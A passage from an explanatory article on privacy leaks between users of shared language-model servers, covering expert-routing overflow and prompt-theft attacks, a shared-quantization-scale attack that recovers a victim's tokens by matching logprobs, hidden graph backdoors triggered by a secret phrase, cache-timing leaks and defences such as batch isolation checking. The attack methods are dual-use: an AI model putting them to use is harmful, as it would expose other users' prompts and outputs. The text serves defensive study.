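The best-documented large models don't use either of the vulnerable designs. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Route Expert by Sequence, Not by Token*, describe picking the top few experts separately for each token as the de facto standard. With no capacity limit, other users' requests then don't affect which experts a token gets. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the model drops no tokens in training or in use. Its successor's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes calculations that give a token bit-for-bit identical output wherever it sits in the batch. The developers wanted this for debugging and consistent training, and they report almost no loss of speed.

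Expert-Choice routing also has a drawback for text generation that is unrelated to security. A model that writes one token at a time can't rank the current token against later ones, because they don't exist yet. They do exist during training, so the ranking leaks information about them. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) calculates that the routing in a nine-layer model could leak more than 50 bits per token about the future, while about 17 bits are enough to identify one token out of 100,000. In an experiment where experts chose from groups of 512 tokens, the model's training error fell abnormally low, and shuffling the tokens removed the effect. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) rejects Expert-Choice routing partly for this reason.

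The prompt-theft attack probably has few targets among today's text generators, though it is hard to be sure because providers of closed models seldom publish their routing rules. Two developments could bring the problem back.

Diffusion language models refine a whole block of text at once, so the objection about future tokens doesn't apply within a block. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing only the router made models faster and more accurate. But experts select from whatever pool of tokens the system gives them, so if that pool holds several users' text, the users compete for places again.

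The other is the search for faster serving. In a Qwen3 model, each token uses eight of 128 experts, but a batch of 16 tokens is expected to need about 82 different experts, and fetching each one from memory takes time. In *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025) guarantee each token only its few most important experts. The token can use others only if the system has already fetched them for someone else's token in the batch. This cut the time spent in expert layers by 39 percent on a 30-billion-parameter model and 15 percent on a larger one, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy.

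But accuracy can then depend heavily on the neighbours. With three guaranteed experts per token, the smaller model scored 51.2 percent on a mathematics competition test without borrowing and 80.0 percent with it. An attacker who could choose the neighbours might push a victim towards the lower score, although nobody seems to have tried this. With five guaranteed experts, the model scored 80.6 percent without borrowing and 81.5 percent with it, so an attacker could lower accuracy much less.

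*XShare* (2026) also selects experts for the batch as a whole. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) brings back capacity limits for models already in use. Its rule keeps each expert's highest-scoring tokens and drops the rest, so an attacker's high-scoring tokens could displace a victim's regardless of their position in the batch.

### Defences and their costs

Removing the capacity limit stops the overflow attack completely, and later experience suggests that the resulting slowdown can be modest. Early training steps for Mellum2 took about 15 percent longer without a limit than with a slack factor of 1.5, and the gap narrowed as the router learned to spread tokens evenly. The slowdown may be different for a provider serving unpredictable prompts. Removing the limit also leaves a service more exposed to the kind of overload that *RepetitionCurse* describes, because a crowded expert delays the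 batch instead of dropping tokens, though delays are usually easier to notice than wrong answers.

The same remedy doesn't suit Expert-Choice routing. To make room for every token, each expert would have to process the whole batch, so the model would no longer save computation by using experts.

Putting the batch in random order takes almost no extra computation. It defeated the overflow attack in Hayes and colleagues' test, though they say it offers no guarantee. For sensitive queries, they suggest running the model twice with different orders and investigating if the answers differ significantly, which doubles the computation for those queries. Yona and colleagues expect randomness to disrupt the tie-break attack as well, but shuffling alone may only slow it down. An attacker who can repeat the query might still recognize a correct guess, because it would be processed in some orders and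 dropped in others, while a wrong guess would get the same treatment every time.

Choosing experts at random, with probabilities based on their scores, makes it harder for an attacker to predict which expert to fill, and this stopped the overflow attack in testing. However, it sends some tokens to less suitable experts and can make the same prompt produce different answers.

The most reliable defence is to prevent one user's tokens from affecting how another's are routed, and Yona and colleagues call preserving this independence a crucial first step. Some tokens can still get more experts than others. Wen and colleagues let the tokens within one user's text compete for a shared budget, so that difficult words get more experts. They warn that competition across users risks leaking information. With an average of eight experts per token, their method averaged 31.5 across five tasks, compared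 with 29.5 for competition across the batch and 29.7 for the standard method. It added less than 1 percent to computation and memory.

*Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each expert a fixed cut-off score learned in training. A token goes to every expert whose cut-off its score exceeds, regardless of the other tokens in the batch. In a test with a 2.4-billion-parameter model, standard routing needed 1.6 times as much training data to perform as well. The number of tokens per expert varies from batch to batch, which makes the load on the hardware less even. The experiments still used a capacity limit to avoid running out of memory, and if a provider kept such a limit while serving customers, experts could overflow again.

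## Keeping users in a shared system separate

The overflow and tie-break attacks both depend on expert routing, so a provider could treat them as faults in one kind of model. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, turned batch isolation into a requirement for any model. They define it as non-interference, a standard idea in computer security. Let F(a, x) be the output a user gets for input a when someone else's input x is in the same batch. Isolation holds if

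F(a, x) = F(a, x′) for every a, x and x′

If the two sides differ for some pair, whoever sent a can learn something about the other input, and whoever sent x can change the answer to a. The definition therefore covers both 2024 attacks, prompt theft (where the attacker sends a) and the overflow attack (where the attacker sends x).

Shumailov co-wrote this paper. He also wrote *Quantamination* with Hayes and others, and that paper is the source of the earlier exception for dense models. Yona did not co-write either paper.

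### One rounding scale for everyone

To save memory and time, serving software often rounds a model's internal values to 8 bits, which allow 256 levels. Dynamic quantization sets the spacing between levels while the model runs, from the largest and smallest values present:

scale = (max − min) / 255

The software divides each value by the scale, rounds to a whole number, and later multiplies by the scale to approximate the original value. (It also adds an offset, which makes no difference in this example.) With some settings, the software takes the maximum and minimum over the whole batch, so one user's values affect how it rounds everyone else's.

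Suppose the attacker's input produces a value of 0.25, and the values in the batch run from −1 to 1. The scale is 2/255, so 0.25 is 31.875 steps, which the software rounds to 32 and restores as about 0.251. If another user's input raises the maximum to 2, the scale becomes 3/255 and 0.25 is 21.25 steps. The software rounds that to 21 and restores it as about 0.247. Small changes like this occur in layer after layer and slightly alter the attacker's logits.

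Foerster and colleagues used these changes to read another user's text while the model was generating it. At each step, a batch of two requests contains one new token from the attacker and one from the victim. The attacker records the logprob of their own most likely token, then repeats the step on a private copy of the model, trying candidates for the victim's token from most to least likely. When the logprob matches to within a millionth, the attacker accepts the candidate and moves to the next token. With an exact copy of the model, the attacker needs to share a batch with the victim only once, whereas the prompt-theft attack needed the victim's message repeatedly.

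In runs that finished within four hours, the attack recovered 99.6 to 100 percent of the tokens in passages of up to 20 tokens. The three models tested were very small, with 1 million to 135 million parameters. One was trained on children's stories, and the attack on it finished all 100 runs on such stories, averaging 424 guesses per token, but only 12 of 100 on WikiText passages and 8 of 100 on news. The attack finished 96 and 88 runs on WikiText against the two general-purpose models. Foerster and colleagues expect real victims' text to be easier to recover, because the model itself would have written it.

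They also tried the attack on image classifiers. They identified the victim's picture of a handwritten digit in 80 to 100 percent of trials when it was among the candidates. Without it among the candidates, they guessed the right digit only 10 to 16 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. An attacker can use the signal to confirm an exact guess but learns little from a near miss. This limits the attack on images more than on text, where the attacker can list every possible token.

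A batch of two is unrealistic for a busy service. In a larger batch, the attacker could fill all but one place with identical requests, though that requires control over who shares the batch. The attack as tested also needs logprobs, so the restrictions providers introduced to protect their weights would hinder it too.

Noise is a further obstacle in production. Foerster and colleagues sent the same short prompt 20 times to a Llama model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. They set the temperature to zero, which should make the model always choose its most likely token, but the logprobs still varied from run to run. Different hardware or software could explain this, and a provider may also adjust how it chooses tokens without telling users. Such noise could easily hide a signal that the attacker has to match to within a millionth. The researchers did not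 test the attack on a live service, so they have shown that the leak exists but not that anyone can exploit it in a commercial system.

They found the shared scale in four widely used programs:

| Software | Affected setting | Shared scale by default? |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Online quantization to FP8, an 8-bit number format | Yes |
| SGLang | FP8 with one scale per batch | No, the operator has to select it |
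| ONNX Runtime | Dynamic 8-bit quantization | Yes |
| PyTorch | Quantization tools that set scales at run time | Yes |

"Default" here means what an operator gets after turning on that kind of quantization. Many services use other settings or none.

Computing a separate scale for each token closes the leak. In the example, the other user's value of 2 would then have no effect on the attacker's token, and 0.25 would come back as 0.251 either way. Most language-model servers already do this when rounding to 8-bit integers because it preserves accuracy better. It can also be faster, since the chip doesn't have to compare values across the whole batch. Scales fixed before deployment also close the leak, but they can't adapt to unusual inputs.

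### Checking a model before deployment

Küchler and colleagues had found the same flaw a year earlier while studying deliberate tampering. Software can represent a model as a graph of operations, such as additions and matrix multiplications. Someone who can edit this graph before deployment can add operations that copy data from one user's place in the batch to another's. The tampered model behaves normally until a request contains a secret phrase. It can then give the attacker the victim's answer, replace that answer, or steer it.

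An ordinary customer can't do this. The researchers think the main risk comes from altered copies of models on public sites. A buyer would have trouble spotting the change, because two of the attacks together added only 19 operations to a model with more than 4,000, and a normal test is very unlikely to include the secret phrase.

Their defence, the Batch Isolation Checker, gives each user's data a numbered label and follows the labels through the graph. A complete list of the users who influenced each value would be very large, so the checker keeps only the lowest and highest labels. When an operation combines two values, the result takes the lower of their lowest labels and the higher of their highest:

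| Operation | Lowest label | Highest label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 2's value times a model weight | 2 | 2 | Depends on one user |
| User 2's value plus another of user 2's values | 2 | 2 | Depends on one user |
| User 2's value plus user 5's value | 2 | 5 | Mixes users |

The last row doesn't show whether users 3 and 4 also contributed, but this doesn't affect the check, because any mixture breaks isolation. A mixture stays detectable after later operations because the lowest label never rises and the highest never falls. The checker certifies the graph if every part of each user's output has only that user's label. In a batch of eight, a shared rounding scale would get the labels 1 and 8, and so would every value rounded with it.

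Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from the Hugging Face site, all in the common ONNX format. It proved 361 safe and found leaks in 269, all from an operation that computes one quantization scale for the whole batch. It reached no verdict on the other 1,050, because it needs fixed data sizes, a known layout for the batch and a rule for every operation in the graph. Leaks made up 43 percent of the files with a verdict, but this is a poor guide to how common they are in models generally, because the researchers had deliberately included 8-bit versions. The leaks appear to be accidental, and the researchers thought they might be hard to exploit.

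Checking even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes, and a provider needs to check each version only once. This makes the checker more practical than trying to anticipate every attack, since it can find a leak before anyone has worked out how to exploit it.

The proof covers only one set of input sizes, so a backdoor that activates only at another size could go undetected unless the provider checks every version it deploys. The proof doesn't cover models whose graph changes while they run. It also assumes that the server and the compiler, which turns the graph into machine instructions, work correctly. The researchers left timing and hardware leaks out of scope.

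### Leaks the checker would miss

Many providers save the intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt starts the same way. This prompt caching makes the answer begin sooner but shouldn't change its content, so the outputs can still satisfy non-interference. However, if strangers share a cache, a fast response suggests that someone else recently sent the same opening.

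Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent a random prompt of 5,000 tokens from one account and a prompt with the same first 95 percent from another. They compared the response times with those for entirely new prompts. Seven providers, including OpenAI for one of its models, shared a cache among all their customers. At least five made changes after the researchers reported this to them.

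Gu and colleagues could detect a known opening but couldn't extract an unknown prompt. An attacker has to guess each token exactly, and each guess enters the cache, which spoils any repeat measurement. Wu, Zhang and colleagues, in *I Know What You Asked*, reconstructed prompts with average success rates of 95 to 99 percent, though some of those rates are for partial reconstructions. But they simulated the service on their own hardware and got their signal from the order in which the software served requests. The live tests are better evidence of what an outsider could do in 2024.

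A separate cache for each user prevents this leak. It also keeps most of the savings, because strangers rarely send prompts with long identical openings. But an intermediary can undo the separation. Fahey (2026) found in *CacheProbe* that OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks kept accounts apart when customers connected directly. OpenRouter, however, sent its customers' requests under its own credentials, so each provider saw them as a single customer. In tests between different OpenRouter accounts, Groq reported reusing cached text 100 percent of the time and OpenAI 4.8 percent. Accounts were isolated again when users supplied their own provider credentials. Fahey finished testing in December 2025, so the arrangement may have changed since.

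Expert choices can also expose a prompt even when users' data isn't mixed. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, recorded which experts OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b chose for each token. The model picks four of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers, which allows 35,960 combinations per layer. The researchers estimated that a token's choices could carry at most 206 bits of information, while about 18 bits are enough to identify one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088.

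They trained a second model on 100 million tokens of examples to turn these records back into text. It recovered 91.2 percent of the tokens in 32-token passages it had not seen. A simpler model that looked at one token at a time recovered 63.1 percent, so the surrounding tokens helped considerably.

This result assumes that the attacker has the full routing record for all 24 layers. A dishonest company running part of the model could see at least some of it, and Nuriyev and Kulp cite earlier work, MoEcho, that inferred expert choices from performance counters on the chip. They didn't collect such measurements or test how much text an incomplete record would reveal. Replacing some of the recorded choices with random ones lowered the accuracy but didn't eliminate the leak. Providers should therefore protect routing logs as carefully as prompts.

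### The cost of identical answers

Even when no data passes between users, the same request can produce slightly different numbers in different batches. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, because each small addition disappears in rounding, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. Serving software uses whichever order is fastest for the current batch size. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which changing only the load on a Qwen3 model changed its final answer to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

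Batch-invariant computation fixes the order of the additions, so a request gets exactly the same output in any batch. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how much this can slow a server. A server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second in its normal mode. When one of the 11 required a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and the rate fell to 415. Their own system reached 911. It generates text normally, then rechecks that request's tokens in fixed-size groups and redoes any that differ.

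Other researchers have since reduced the slowdown from making every request reproducible. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoRun* that existing batch-invariant methods cut throughput by up to 74 percent. Their system processes each prompt alone, then pads the batch to a constant size while the model writes. Its throughput was 15 to 324 percent higher than that of those methods. Xin and colleagues kept most of the standard fast routines and fixed only the settings that would otherwise vary with the batch. Each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the reproducible modes built into vLLM and SGLang. However, the operator has to tune the system to the expected traffic, and in one test the wrong tuning made responses more than four times slower.

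The built-in modes also don't always work. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Vosti* that these modes gave identical results across different batches for a Llama model but not for Gemma3-4B, a small Google model. On Gemma, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in 193 or 242 of 296 comparisons, depending on the attention software. Qin and colleagues built an engine with a formal proof that each request's logits depend only on its own history. It passed every test but was slower than the normal modes of both programs.

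Batch-invariant computation protects privacy less than its name suggests. Gond and colleagues point out that the rounding differences come from how the software groups a token's own numbers, not from the values of other users' tokens. The differences might reveal something about the size of the batch, but probably not what anyone wrote. Content leaks through steps that combine users' data by design, and fixing the order of additions doesn't remove those steps. Xin and colleagues note that FP8 scales can still span the batch, so an operator also needs scales that are either fixed or set separately for each token. Expert capacity and Expert-Choice routing need their own fixes for the same reason, and caches can still leak through timing.

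Batch-invariant computation could help an attacker if used alone. It removes some of the noise that makes the shared-scale attack difficult in production, as well as the small differences that can break a tie between a correct guess and the victim's token. A provider concerned mainly about privacy should therefore separate users' scales and routing first, which is also cheaper.

Reproducible answers would also help the detector for stolen weights described earlier, because an intruder would have much less room to hide data if a second server could reproduce every answer exactly.

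vLLM and SGLang both offer reproducible modes, but operators have to turn them on. In January 2026, Gond and colleagues described their use as largely confined to debugging and verification. DeepSeek has gone further by using the batch-invariant calculations mentioned earlier in both training and serving. To limit the cost, as *DeepSeek-V4* explains, its engineers wrote a second attention routine that spreads one long text over several parts of the chip while adding the numbers in the same order. Privacy is not among their stated reasons, and there is no clear public evidence that any commercial provider has adopted batch-invariant computation to protect its users' privacy.
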